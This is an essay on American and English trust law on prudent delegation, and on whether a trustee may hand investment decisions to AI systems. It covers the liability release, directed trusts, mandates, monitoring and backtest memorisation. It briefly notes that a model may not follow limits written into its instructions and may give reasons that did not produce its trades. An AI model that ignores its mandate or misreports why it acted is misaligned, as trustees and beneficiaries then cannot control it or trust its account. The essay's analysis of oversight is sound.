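# Prudent Delegation and the Duty to Monitor in Trust Law, Applied to AI

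## How trust law came to allow delegation, and on what conditions

American trust law allows a trustee to delegate work to someone else, provided that the trustee takes care in choosing that person, setting the terms of the work and checking on it afterwards. This rule is called prudent delegation. For most of the twentieth century, the official rule largely prohibited such delegation. The subject now matters for AI because a trustee or pension manager can give the same work to software, which raises the questions of whether the law allows it and who pays if it goes badly.

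In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds and manages property for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). The person who creates the trust is called the settlor. For example, a parent might leave shares to a bank with instructions to pay the income to a child until the child turns thirty and then hand over the shares. The bank holds the shares but can't use them for its own benefit. It is a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to act loyally and carefully in another's interest.

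"Prudence" is the legal term for the standard of care, skill and caution that applies to a trustee. *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (Begleiter, 1999) traces it to *Harvard College v. Amory*, an 1830 Massachusetts case. The court told trustees to observe how "men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" and to consider the safety of the capital as well as the income when investing. It meant the test to be flexible, but later courts turned it into fixed categories of permitted and forbidden investments. New York's highest court rejected common stocks in *King v. Talbot* (1869), partly because it thought trustees who bought shares in a company had in effect delegated the trust to the company's directors.

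### The nondelegation rule and why it failed

The American Law Institute, a body made up largely of academics and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 171 of its Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959) gave trustees a duty not to delegate "acts which the trustee can reasonably be required personally to perform". The official comment applied this duty to investment: "A trustee cannot properly delegate to another power to select investments."

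Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, found one good reason for the rule against delegation. A trustee may not resign without a court's permission, and a trustee who could give the whole job to an agent would in effect install a successor without the safeguards that go with a change of trustee. That is a reason to forbid delegating the whole job, but it doesn't apply to hiring a specialist for one function.

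The other reasons for barring delegation were weaker. Some settlors may care a great deal about who personally runs the trust, but Langbein thought such cases practically unknown in investment matters, and such a settlor could write a ban on delegation into the trust. Another concern was "double dipping", where the trust pays both the trustee and an outside manager for the same investment work. Trustees already had a separate duty to keep expenses reasonable, which deals with overcharging more directly.

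The rule also had to let trustees use agents for some tasks, such as painting a house. Courts tried to separate "ministerial" acts, which a trustee could delegate, from "discretionary" acts, which a trustee could not. This didn't work, because even a gardener uses discretion in deciding which branches to cut. The 1959 Restatement admitted that it had no clear-cut line to offer and instead listed five factors, including the amount of discretion involved, the value of the property and whether the act called for professional skill that the trustee lacked. Langbein calls the exercise a labelling game and quotes an earlier article by William Cary and Craig Bright: "even the most menial of tasks involves some discretion".

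The rule against delegation failed in a different way for investment, which was supposed to be the easy case. A trustee could hire an adviser but had to judge each recommendation independently. In practice, many trustees approved whatever the adviser recommended. Langbein and Richard Posner had already argued in 1976 that a trustee who does this routinely is delegating the selection of investments, even if the trustee formally approves each one. People defended the rule partly as a guard against double dipping, but it led to double dipping because the trust paid for both the advice and the make-work of approving it.

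The old rule also focused lawsuits on the wrong question. When a beneficiary challenged a bad investment, the two sides argued about whether the trustee had exercised judgment independently of the adviser. They had much less reason to argue about whether the trustee had picked a competent adviser, given sensible instructions or monitored the results. This is probably Langbein's best point against the old rule, because a trustee can produce evidence of personal judgment just by signing things, which does little for the beneficiaries.

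### The reversal

By the 1990s much of the law already allowed delegation. Almost all trust law consists of default rules, which a settlor can replace by writing different terms, and well-drafted trusts routinely replaced the rule against delegation. The ban therefore mostly hurt people with bad lawyers or no lawyers. In 1964 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states to enact, approved a statute that let trustees employ agents for any act of administration, "whether or not discretionary", but only sixteen states adopted it. By Langbein's count, 34 states and the District of Columbia adopted its 1972 statute on charitable endowments, which let governing boards delegate investment. ERISA, the 1974 federal law on private pension and benefit plans, let plans delegate the management of their assets but limited who could manage them.

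The final pressure to allow delegation came from modern portfolio theory, under which investors judge each holding by what it adds to the risk and return of the whole portfolio, and diversify widely. Few family members or small-town lawyers serving as trustees could do this alone. Langbein compares the skill involved to stomach surgery. So when the American Law Institute rewrote the law of trust investment in a volume of its Restatement (Third) completed in 1992, it also rewrote the law of delegation.

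Section 171 of that volume still begins with a duty to act personally, but adds "except as a prudent person might delegate those responsibilities to others". Section 227, which contains the new rule on prudent investing, requires the trustee to be prudent in deciding whether and how to delegate. *The Stripping of the Trust* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2014) records that these are now sections 80 and 90 of the full Restatement (Third). Section 80 compares the trustee with a prudent person "of comparable skill".

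The new rule does not bar trustees from delegating a task just because it calls for a lot of judgment. The official comment treats an "imprudent failure to delegate" as an abuse of the trustee's discretion, and the comment on investing adds that a trustee may sometimes have a duty to delegate. A relative serving as trustee who knows nothing about investing and insists on picking shares alone may therefore be in breach, just like one who hands the money to someone dishonest. Trustees still may not give away the entire trusteeship. Langbein concludes that the change was smaller than it looked, since well-advised settlors had long been able to arrange for delegation, and describes the reforms as "directed as much to candor as to substance".

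### Section 9, step by step

The Uniform Law Commission codified the new rule in section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), for which Langbein was the drafting committee's reporter. Every state has now enacted the prudent investor rule, according to *Risk Management and the Prudent Investor Rule* (2020). The wording differs slightly from state to state. Rhode Island General Laws' *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1996) has the usual four subsections.

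**Subsection (a): the trustee's care.** A trustee may hand over an investment or management task if a prudent trustee "of comparable skills" could properly do the same in that situation. The answer therefore depends partly on who the trustee is. A schoolteacher looking after a nephew's inheritance has more reason to hire a manager than a bank with its own analysts. The trustee must then use "reasonable care, skill, and caution" in three tasks:

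- selecting the agent;
- establishing the scope and terms of the delegation, which have to fit the purposes and terms of the trust;
- periodically reviewing the agent's actions, to monitor both performance and compliance with the terms.

A manager can respect every agreed limit on risk and still do badly. If a manager makes money while ignoring those limits, a trustee who checks only the returns will miss the breach.

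The official comment to section 9, reprinted with Colorado Revised Statutes' *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1995), says trustees should also balance the expected benefits of delegating against the likely cost. A trustee whose usual fee covers investing should ordinarily charge less after hiring someone else to do it.

Under subsection (b), the agent owes the trust a duty "to exercise reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation". Those terms define the duty, so a trustee who writes vague ones leaves the trust with little to enforce. *A Trustee's Handbook* (Loring and Rounds, 2025) quotes the Restatement's broader comment that an agent who accepts a trust function "assumes a fiduciary role with fiduciary responsibilities".

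Under subsection (c), a trustee who has complied with subsection (a) is not liable to the beneficiaries or the trust "for the decisions or actions of the agent". A trustee who chose an excellent manager but never looked at the account again does not qualify for this release. By contrast, in *Meek v. Behrens*, a 1927 Washington case, the court treated a trustee who delegated as a guarantor, responsible for any loss whether or not the delegation had caused it.

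**Subsection (d)** provides that an agent who accepts the work submits to the jurisdiction of the courts of the state whose law governs the trust. Otherwise, a Rhode Island trust with a manager in another state might first have to argue over where it could sue.

The release removes the trustee as a defendant, the agent's duty makes the agent a defendant instead, and the rule on jurisdiction lets the trust's home courts reach the agent. In the official comment printed in Colorado Revised Statutes, the drafters say that beneficiaries can rely on the trustee to enforce the terms against the agent. This is a little awkward, because the trustee who hired the agent may be reluctant to disclose that the agent did badly.

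Some states have added protections for beneficiaries. The Kansas Legislature (2000) holds an investment agent to the same standards as the trustee and also makes the agent liable to each beneficiary. In Wyoming, the agent submits to the state's courts even if the agency agreement provides otherwise (FindLaw, *Delegation by trustee*). In Maine, a beneficiary can ask a court to review the agent's employment and pay, and the court can order the agent to refund any excess pay (FindLaw).

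Courts judge all of this conduct by the information available to the trustee at the time. The Alaska Legislature's official summary of the Act ties compliance to "the facts existing at the time" of the trustee's decision or action, and the 1993 draft that Langbein quotes calls the rule a standard of "conduct, not outcome". So a crash that wipes out a third of the portfolio does not by itself make the choice of manager imprudent. A careless choice is still imprudent if the portfolio has a lucky year, although beneficiaries who have lost nothing will have little to sue for. Because review is periodic, the decision to keep a manager is judged on the facts at each review. Keeping a manager who was a sensible choice in January may be indefensible by June if the reports in between showed trouble.

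Section 9 covers only "investment and management functions". Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, the Commission's general statute on trusts, repeats the scheme almost word for word but applies it to "duties and powers", as in Vermont Statutes' *Delegation by trustee* (2009). A trustee can therefore also delegate record-keeping and tax filings, and possibly some decisions about payments to beneficiaries, if a prudent trustee of comparable skills would delegate them.

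### The dispute over the release

Some commentators object to subsection (c). Loring and Rounds write that nobody has seriously explained why, when a delegation goes wrong, the loss should move from the trustee to the beneficiaries. Both may be innocent, but the trustee chose to delegate. They also note that Sterk (2010), in *Rethinking Trust Law Reform*, emphatically declines to endorse the shift. Sterk argues more broadly that the reforms of the 1990s govern trustees by vague standards that give beneficiaries little protection against agency costs, the losses that arise when the person managing the money has different interests from the person it belongs to. Sterk would replace these standards with "safe harbors", investment choices that the law approves in advance.

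Hofri-Winogradow adds that if the agent is insolvent, the beneficiaries bear a loss that the trustee would usually have borne under the older law, and that easier delegation means more agents, each collecting a fee.

Langbein replies that a trustee is not an insurer. If trustees had to guarantee everything their agents did, they would avoid hiring agents, and beneficiaries would be left with amateurs managing their money. The official comment in Colorado Revised Statutes presents section 9 as a balance, in which the trustee's duties of care and the agent's own responsibility protect beneficiaries.

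How much is in dispute depends on why the money was lost. If the agent was careful and the market fell, nobody pays, but a trustee who had invested personally and prudently would not have paid either, so the release only treats the two trustees alike. If the agent was careless and has money, the trust can recover from the agent, at the cost of a lawsuit. The hard case is a careless agent who can't pay or whose contract excludes liability. Even then, the trustee does not always escape liability, because a trustee who never asked about the agent's finances, or who signed away any claim for reckless mismanagement, will struggle to show care under subsection (a).

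The critics have the stronger argument when an agent looked sound at every review and then collapsed. Langbein's defence rests on the need to encourage delegation, yet he maintains in the same article that settlors who wanted delegation could already get it. Hofri-Winogradow uses this point to argue that the reform gained beneficiaries very little. Melanie Leslie, whose work Hofri-Winogradow cites, would keep the release from liability for lay trustees but make professional trustees answer for their agents in every case. This split seems reasonable, since a bank can insure against a failed agent or build the risk into its fees, while an uncle serving for free can do neither. Without such a split, beneficiaries are protected against a careless agent only if the trust can sue that agent and collect.

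## Whether an AI system can be the agent, and who bears the loss

Under section 9, an agent is meant to replace the trustee as the defendant, but software can't do this because it owns nothing and no court can order it to appear. So when a trustee lets an AI system manage investments, the trustee's release from liability may depend on whether the system counts as an "agent." Some lawyers think it can be one. Others hold that an agent must be a legal person, in which case either the firm behind the system is the agent or there is no agent.

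### The case that an AI system qualifies

Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* (2026), concludes that an AI system can "likely" serve as a permissible agent if the trustee properly selects, instructs and reviews it. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act doesn't define "agent" or require the agent to be human or hold particular credentials, and Palkowski found no state or federal statute that bars AI systems outright from the role. The Act does specify what the trustee must do, and courts have also focused on that. In *O'Neill v. O'Neill* (2006), an Ohio appeals court set out the trustee's three tasks of selecting, instructing and reviewing the agent. In *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005), a Pennsylvania court confirmed that a fiduciary who performs these tasks is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions.

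The history of the rule gives this reading some support. If courts treat an AI system as only a tool, a trustee can approve its trades every morning without reading them, as trustees did with their advisers' picks under the old law. If courts treated the system as an agent, they would examine in any lawsuit how the trustee tested it, what limits the trustee set and whether anyone checked the results.

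The legal authority is thin, though. The delegation cases Palkowski cites date from 1997 to 2018, and the article describes none of them as involving AI. If the only possible agent in a case is a person or a firm, the court has no reason to ask whether an agent must be one. Palkowski also calls the delegation rules largely uniform across the states, but according to the FDIC's *Asset Management* (2025), a chapter in the US bank regulator's manual for trust examiners, delegation was the part of the Act that states most often left out, at least as of 2004. The article ends by calling AI "a delegated tool", which obscures the problem, because section 9 releases a trustee from liability for what an agent does but not for what the trustee does with a tool.

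### English law and the need for a legal person

Brown's *AI and trusteeship* (2025) reaches the opposite result for English law. Brown reads the Trustee Act 2000 as allowing delegation only to legal persons, meaning humans and bodies such as companies that can owe duties and be sued. An AI system may do operational work, such as keeping records or calculating each beneficiary's share, and may be the trustee's "de facto agent" in doing it, but it can't hold or exercise a trustee's discretion.

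The rest of the English scheme also assumes an agent who can make a promise. Brown's earlier article, *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, goes through the main provisions. Section 11 lets trustees authorise "any person" to exercise the functions that the Act allows them to delegate. Section 22 requires them to keep the arrangement under review and step in where appropriate. Under section 23, the English counterpart of the American release, the trustee is not liable for the agent's defaults unless the trustee was careless in making or reviewing the arrangement. For asset management, section 15 also requires a written agreement and a policy statement, which guides the agent on how to invest. The agent must agree to comply with the policy statement. An AI system can't give that agreement, even though it might follow the statement more faithfully than a human manager would.

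Section 5 adds a duty to take "proper advice" before investing. Brown, drawing on a textbook, writes that AI output can't count as proper advice because the adviser needs a licence under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Trustee Act itself requires only that the advice come from a person whom the trustee reasonably believes to be qualified. A chatbot fails that test too, because it is not a person.

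Brown's line between operational and discretionary work is harder to defend because it closely resembles the line between ministerial and discretionary acts that failed in America. Software that keeps a portfolio at 60% shares and 40% bonds sounds operational, yet it may choose which shares to sell and when. English trustees can also delegate investment discretion to a human manager or a firm, so the reason for excluding AI has to be its lack of legal personality rather than the discretion it would exercise.

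Brown also argues that trusteeship needs judgment that AI lacks. One example is the 1987 case *Lloyds Bank v Duker*, in which a beneficiary entitled to 46/80ths of a trust's shares in a company asked for them. Those shares would have given the beneficiary control of the company, and so more than 46/80ths of the value, so the court had the trustee sell all the shares and divide the money. Brown considers such decisions beyond AI's current capabilities. This part of the argument is weak, because accounting for a control premium is standard in valuation and today's AI systems can spot one. The argument from legal personality doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

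Brown's comparison with self-driving cars is more useful. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for an accident from the driver to insurers, software developers and manufacturers if the car was driving itself. Section 9 can also release a trustee and make the agent answerable instead, but its drafters in 1994 had human managers and firms in mind.

### The firm behind the software

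If the agent must be a legal person, the obvious candidates are the adviser who runs the AI system and the company that supplies it. Tracz (2026) offers some support for this view in the introduction to *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule* (reprinted by LexBlog, 2026), where he argues that because AI has limitations, a trustee exercising reasonable care needs to know about an agent's use of it. Here the agent is someone who uses AI as one of their methods. This fits an adviser well, but it doesn't settle what happens when a trustee runs the software without one.

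In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks proposes placing fiduciary duties on the firm that deploys an AI system. Whether those duties arise would depend on how the firm markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself, and how users actually rely on it. Firms could not disclaim the duties in standard terms of service. Marks thinks courts could adopt the proposal now, without new legislation.

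Federal pension law already comes close to requiring the agent to be a firm. Under section 3(38) of ERISA, a plan's "investment manager" must, broadly, be a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company that has acknowledged in writing that it is a fiduciary of the plan. A registered adviser who uses AI can qualify, but the AI itself can't, because software can't register or sign the acknowledgement. ERISA also makes anyone who exercises discretion over plan assets a fiduciary, as Langbein explains, so an adviser can't avoid being one by leaving the acknowledgement unsigned.

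State trust law has no such list. Section 9(d) refers to an agent "accepting the delegation of a trust function". A company that sells a software licence can plausibly reply that it accepted only a payment, and if that reply succeeds, the trust has no agent.

### Whether the release works without someone to sue

An AI system can't owe the duty that section 9(b) places on an agent, pay damages for breaching it, or appear in the courts that section 9(d) refers to. The stricter version that the Kansas Legislature enacted suits AI even less, because it also makes the agent liable to each beneficiary, and software can't bear that liability.

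A trustee could still claim the release on the wording of the Act. Section 9(c) protects a trustee who "complies with the requirements of subsection (a)", and subsection (a) lists only the trustee's own tasks. It doesn't require the agent to be able to pay. A trustee who chose a human agent carefully keeps the release even if the agent goes bankrupt. On this argument, an AI system is the extreme case of an agent with no money.

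The argument is probably wrong, because "agent" in subsection (c) should mean the same thing as in subsection (b), where the agent owes the trust a duty. The official comment, reprinted in the FDIC's *Fiduciary Law Excerpts or Digest of Applicable Laws, Regulations and Principles* (2025), links the two subsections by presenting the agent's duty as the beneficiaries' protection once the trustee is no longer liable. When the agent is software, there is nobody to enforce that duty against. A bankrupt manager may also be unable to cover the loss, but the manager owed a duty, and the trustee could have asked about the manager's finances and insurance before delegating.

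The comment also raises a more direct objection, that a trustee could not prudently accept an exculpation clause (a term that frees someone from liability) that leaves the trust "without recourse against reckless mismanagement". If no firm is liable for an AI system, a trustee who hands money to it leaves the trust equally without recourse, because there is nobody to sue. That trustee has arguably failed to take care over the terms of the delegation, and would lose the release even if Palkowski is right that software can be an agent.

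The safer view is therefore that the AI system is a tool in law, even where it is an AI delegate in fact, meaning a system to which someone has handed the decision. The trustee is then responsible for the decision as the trustee's own, but is not a guarantor, because courts still judge the decision without hindsight. They ask whether the investment itself was prudent, whereas with a human agent they ask whether the trustee took care in choosing, instructing and monitoring the agent. A trustee who tested an AI system thoroughly and reviewed it every month could meet the standard for using a human agent but still fail the standard for using a tool, if the system bought something that no prudent investor would hold.

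### A $300,000 loss

Suppose a trust holds $2 million and, on an AI system's decision, puts 40% of it ($800,000) into the shares of one company. The shares fall 37.5%, to $500,000, and the trust loses $300,000. The Act requires trustees to diversify unless special circumstances justify doing otherwise. Suppose that this trust has none, such as an instruction to keep a family business. Somebody has then probably been careless, and who pays depends on how the AI system came to make the decision. (The trust might recover a little less than $300,000. A prudent trustee could have held 5% of the trust in the same shares and lost $37,500 on them.)

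If a registered investment adviser ran the AI system, the adviser is the agent. The trust can sue the adviser for failing to take reasonable care to comply with the mandate (the written terms of the delegation), such as a 10% cap on any single holding. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the adviser. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, tells its members that their obligations "do not diminish when the initiating agent is a machine". The law firm Proskauer expects the Securities and Exchange Commission to judge advisers' use of AI under their ordinary duty of care, now that the Commission has withdrawn its 2023 proposal on AI and conflicts of interest (discussed by Palkowski). The trustee is still released from liability if the choice of adviser, the mandate and the reviews were all sound. In Tracz's view, this requires the trustee to have known that the adviser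 used AI.

The trustee could still end up paying. If the mandate said only "seek growth", the adviser may have complied with it. The adviser could also have complied with a mandate that limits the size of each trade because, as the CFA Institute points out, concentration can build up in a portfolio without any single trade breaking a limit. A trustee who wrote such a mandate, or who read two quarterly reports showing 40% in one company and did nothing, will struggle to show care under subsection (a). If the trustee did everything right and the adviser is insolvent, the beneficiaries bear the loss.

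Now suppose that the trustee licensed the same software "as is", with no promises from the seller about how well it works. The supplier will say that it sold a product and never took on a trust function. If the court agrees, there was no agent, so the trustee is not released from liability and owes the trust for an undiversified investment. If the court decides that the supplier was an agent, the trustee has to justify signing terms that left the trust so little to claim. The trustee may be able to do so, because the official comment condemns clauses that excuse reckless or wilful wrongdoing, and an "as is" term that covers only ordinary defects might be a fair bargain for a cheap product. The trustee would then not be liable, the supplier would rely on the contract, and the beneficiaries would lose $300,000. But the supplier has a good argument that it was never an agent, so the trustee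 is more likely to pay.

Local rules on jurisdiction add little here. In Missouri, for example, an agent submits to the state's courts "even if the delegation agreement provides otherwise" (Justia, *2023 Missouri Revised Statutes*, 2023). This rule would override a clause sending disputes to the supplier's home state, but only if the supplier is an agent.

A trustee who asks a general chatbot a question and buys shares based on the answer has not delegated anything. Palkowski quotes *Woodward School for Girls v. City of Quincy* (2014), in which the highest court in Massachusetts said that a trustee who receives investment advice "is not required to follow it", so the trustee bears the loss. It is much less clear whether the trustee could recover it from the chatbot's maker. In IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University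 School of Law, calls responsibility for AI financial advice "really unresolved". Under Marks's proposal, a company that sold its chatbot as a financial adviser would be more exposed to liability than one whose users imagined an authority that the chatbot never claimed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a New York state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, was promoting a bill to create a right to sue over chatbots.

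A trustee who wants the protection of section 9 therefore has good reason to hire an adviser who uses AI, even if the same software costs less to use directly, and part of the adviser's fee then pays for having someone who can be sued.

### Trusts that may leave nobody liable

A trust's own terms can remove even these defendants. *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026) is about directed trusts, in which the settlor gives a third person, the trust director, control over matters such as investment, and the trustee carries out the director's instructions. Erskine counts 47 states that authorise such trusts and says that in many places the director need not be a fiduciary.

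Erskine imagines a trust of this kind whose director lets an AI platform move the money with no human review. An exculpation clause protects the trustee, who is following instructions. The director has no fiduciary duty, and the AI system is not a person. The settlor has waived all disclosure, so the beneficiaries don't know that the trust exists. Erskine concludes that "no one is responsible" and describes the arrangement as lawful in several jurisdictions.

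How far an exculpatory clause can protect the trustee depends on the state. Suppose the trustee in the $300,000 example switched on the licensed software and never looked at the account again. Under the text published by the Maine Legislature, a clause can't excuse bad faith or reckless indifference to the purposes of the trust, and a court might well find this trustee reckless. According to the ACTEC Foundation's *Uses of Exculpatory Clauses in Wills and Trusts*, around 35 states have that standard. New York is stricter and won't enforce a clause that excuses a lack of reasonable care. In Delaware a clause fails only for the trustee's own wilful misconduct, and forgetting about the software is hard to call wilful.

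The gap that Erskine describes exists mainly because the settlor agreed to the terms, and a settlor can avoid it by refusing them. Under the same terms, a human director who put 40% of the trust into one company on a hunch would leave the beneficiaries just as badly off. AI probably makes the problem worse. Erskine points to automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems even when they are wrong, and argues that it grows when nobody faces consequences for failing to check. The system's reasoning may also be opaque to everyone involved, which makes carelessness harder to prove.

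### AI as the trustee

A few writers would make the AI system the trustee rather than have a trustee delegate to it. Anselmo Reyes, whose work Brown summarises, thinks AI could be an "acceptable trustee" for trusts that people set up deliberately. In Reyes's view, it would be cheaper and more consistent than a human trustee, human "protectors" would assist it, and contract claims would deal with programming errors. *Legacy Planning Once Removed*, a podcast from the law firm McGuireWoods, discusses an AI system trained on the settlor's values, which could answer questions about the settlor's wishes long after their death. According to the podcast, current law seems to rule out such a system as a trustee because most states accept only individuals or certain entities such as banks.

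A company could hold the office instead and follow the AI system's guidance. The beneficiaries would then have someone to sue, but they could recover only as much as the company owns. A company set up just for this purpose, with no capital or insurance, would protect them little better than the software.

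## Choosing, instructing and monitoring an AI tool

A trustee who uses an AI tool needs evidence of care whether or not a court would call the tool an agent. If an adviser runs the tool, the trustee must show care in choosing, instructing and monitoring the adviser, which includes asking about the tool. If the trustee runs it alone, evidence of the same care helps to show that the investments themselves were prudent.

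### Choosing

The law firm Reinhart (2025) describes a duty to investigate the facts relevant to a decision, which "precludes fiduciaries from jumping to conclusions". Before choosing an AI tool, Palkowski says, a trustee should examine its past performance, data sources, methods, risk controls and conflicts of interest, as well as the supplier's expertise and openness. One example of a conflict is a fund company's tool that keeps recommending the company's own funds.

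Past performance is the hardest of these to judge. Tracz, in the introduction that LexBlog reprinted, gives three reasons why markets are difficult for AI: their patterns change over time, there is little financial data to learn from, and most price movement is noise. Suppose a tool beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. After T years, the average gap has a standard error of 10/√T points. A rough test for ruling out luck is usually that the advantage be at least twice its standard error, which would take 100 years for a 2-point advantage. Even a 5-point advantage would take 16 years, and the supplier will have replaced the model long before then.

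Suppliers of AI investment tools rely on historical tests, in which the tool picks investments for past dates and someone works out what they would have earned. These tests can be badly misleading when the tool uses a language model. Text up to 2025 includes reports that Nvidia's shares more than tripled in 2023. If a model trained on that text is asked to choose shares as of January 2023, it may pick Nvidia because of those reports.

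Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested for this in *The Memorization Problem*. They asked language models for economic figures, stock returns and other financial data from before the models' training cutoff, and found that the models could recall the exact values of key economic variables. Telling a model to ignore everything after a given date didn't fix the problem. Hiding company names didn't reliably fix it either, because the models could often identify the company from a few clues.

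Earlier studies had reported good results for trading strategies based on language models, but they covered short periods and a handful of stocks. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks, and most of the advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. The result is more damaging because the models' memory of past prices should have helped them in these tests. The models tested are now old, and today's may invest better, but newer models have also been trained on more of the history that a supplier would test them on.

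A trustee should therefore ask for the date on which the model's training data ends and give little weight to results from before it. The model can't have learned later results in training, but there won't be many of them. A few months of trial runs without real money can show whether the tool obeys limits and what its trading costs, but not whether it is good at picking shares. A trustee who chooses a tool based on such trials has a weak case for it over a cheap index fund.

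An AI tool's opacity makes it harder for a trustee to prove they took care. Palkowski warns that a trustee may struggle to show they selected a "black box" prudently, and Manatt's *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties* describes a similar conflict between opacity and advisers' duty to have a reasonable, independently formed basis for their advice. This worry is partly overstated, since trustees can't directly observe a human manager's reasoning either. But a human manager can testify about why they bought something, and a lawyer can cross-examine them. An AI tool can write out reasons on request, but those reasons may not be what produced the trade.

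The more serious problem is a supplier who won't disclose the training data or its end date, because the trustee then can't tell whether the historical test is reliable. In that case, it may be prudent to choose another supplier. Otherwise, the trustee's best evidence is a dated file recording the version tested, the results, the questions put to the supplier and the answers. The lawyer Michael Abbott says in Foley & Lardner's *Michael Abbott Highlights AI Risks for Retirement Plan Fiduciaries* (2026) that using an AI tool "is not the end of the game for engaging in a proper process".

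### Instructing

In the mandate, Palkowski would have trustees specify which functions the tool may automate, what it may buy, how much risk it may take and how much cash it must keep available, and reserve material decisions such as a change of investment objective. For the $2 million trust in the earlier example, part of the mandate might read:

- The tool may buy US-listed shares, broad index funds and Treasury bonds. It may not borrow, use derivatives or buy cryptocurrency.
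- No purchase may take the trust's direct holding in one company above 5% of the trust's market value.
- If rising prices take a holding above 6%, the trustee decides within five business days whether to sell.
- The trustee alone decides on payments to beneficiaries, changes of objective and any move to a new version of the model.

The 5% limit initially allows $100,000 in any one company. If it also counted shares held through funds, a trust with $1.2 million in an index fund whose largest company made up 8% of the fund would already hold $96,000 of that company and could buy only $4,000 more. The 6% threshold allows for price changes, since a holding bought at exactly 5% would break a strict limit the first time it outperformed the rest of the portfolio. The shares would have to gain about 21% while everything else stayed flat before the trustee heard about it. A limit on each industry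 would also be sensible, since five chip makers at 5% each would put a quarter of the trust in one industry.

A language model is likely, but not certain, to follow a limit written into its instructions. The trustee should therefore have the broker's system reject any order that would break the limit. The CFA Institute recommends approving such limits through the same channels as the investment policy, and separating the people who can change an AI agent's logic from those who run it, so that no team can "quietly increase autonomy".

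Software can't enforce every instruction. A settlor may have wanted the trustee to be generous if a daughter fell ill, and a limit on orders can't express that wish. The trustee can ask the model to take it into account, but should still make the decision.

The trustee also needs a contract that supports the mandate. The official comment in Colorado Revised Statutes treats setting careful terms as part of the trustee's own duty, so it objects to exculpation clauses that leave no recourse for reckless mismanagement. It cites ERISA's restrictions on such clauses as an example, but those restrictions protect a pension plan only against its fiduciaries, and a software supplier will usually deny being one.

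Ordinary AI products come with terms that would worry those drafters. OpenAI's consumer terms of use, effective December 2024, offer the service "as is" and cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 had the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments. A trustee paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI, less than 0.1% of a $300,000 loss.

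A cap differs slightly from the clause that the comment describes, because it leaves the trust something to claim. State law may also override part of the cap. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. That helps a trust whose supplier harmed it deliberately, but the comment also covers recklessness, and a trust that can claim only $240 from a reckless supplier has almost no recourse. A trustee who wants to hand over investment decisions should negotiate a business contract that lifts the cap for recklessness and requires the supplier to carry insurance. If the supplier refuses, the trustee has a good reason to use an adviser or another product.

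### Monitoring

The US Supreme Court has decided two pension cases about a fiduciary's duties after the initial choice. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), employees complained that their retirement plan offered retail versions of mutual funds when nearly identical, cheaper institutional versions were available. ERISA generally allows six years to sue. The plan had added three of the funds in 1999 and the employees sued in 2007, so the lower courts held that the claims about those three came too late. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Drawing on trust law, it held that a fiduciary has "a continuing duty to monitor trust investments and remove imprudent ones", separate from the duty to choose well at the start. A failure to monitor within the previous six years could therefore support a claim, however old the original choice was.

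In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), employees alleged that their plans charged excessive fees and offered needlessly expensive funds. An appeals court ruled against them, partly because the plans also offered the cheap index funds they said they wanted. The Supreme Court sent the case back because fiduciaries must evaluate each investment they offer and remove an imprudent one within a reasonable time. So an employer who adds an AI portfolio service to a plan can't defend that choice by showing that the plan also offers good index funds.

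Neither case involves AI or sets how often to review, and the Court in *Hughes* accepted that fiduciaries may reasonably reach different judgments. State trust law under section 9 requires only that review be periodic. Tracz recommends that the trustee examine an agent's AI practices during that review. Palkowski is more detailed, recommending tests of whether the tool has kept to its limits and reviews of updates, model changes and odd results. Both identify the right things to review, but a fixed schedule is a poor way to time the reviews.

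Suppose the tool has the 5% mandate but nobody set up the block on orders. On 10 January the tool puts $400,000, or 20% of the trust, into one company, and by 31 March the shares have fallen 40%. A trustee who reviews the account quarterly finds $240,000 left. The $100,000 the mandate allowed would have lost $40,000 anyway, so the avoidable loss is the $120,000 lost on the other $300,000. An automatic check at the end of each day would have found the breach on 10 January. If the trustee sold the extra shares the next morning, after a 2% fall, the avoidable loss would be $6,000.

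The quarterly review could also miss the breach. If the tool bought on 10 January and sold on 20 March, the holdings on 31 March would show no breach, and only the record of trades would show what happened. Even a daily check would miss shares bought at ten in the morning and sold at three, and only the block on orders deals with trades like that.

An AI tool with a loose mandate can lose a lot of money between quarterly reviews. In Alpha Arena, a live trial in October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with the same instructions and market data. After a little over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. One short run is almost no evidence of which model invests better, and no prudent trustee would allow these trades, but the trial shows how differently models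 can behave under the same instructions.

Model updates can also make the trustee's tests out of date. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in February, the trustee's January tests were run on a different system. The new model may be better on average but apply the mandate differently or trade more often. The contract should require notice of such changes, and the trustee should rerun the tests before letting the new version trade. Staying on the old version is only a temporary solution, since suppliers eventually withdraw old models.

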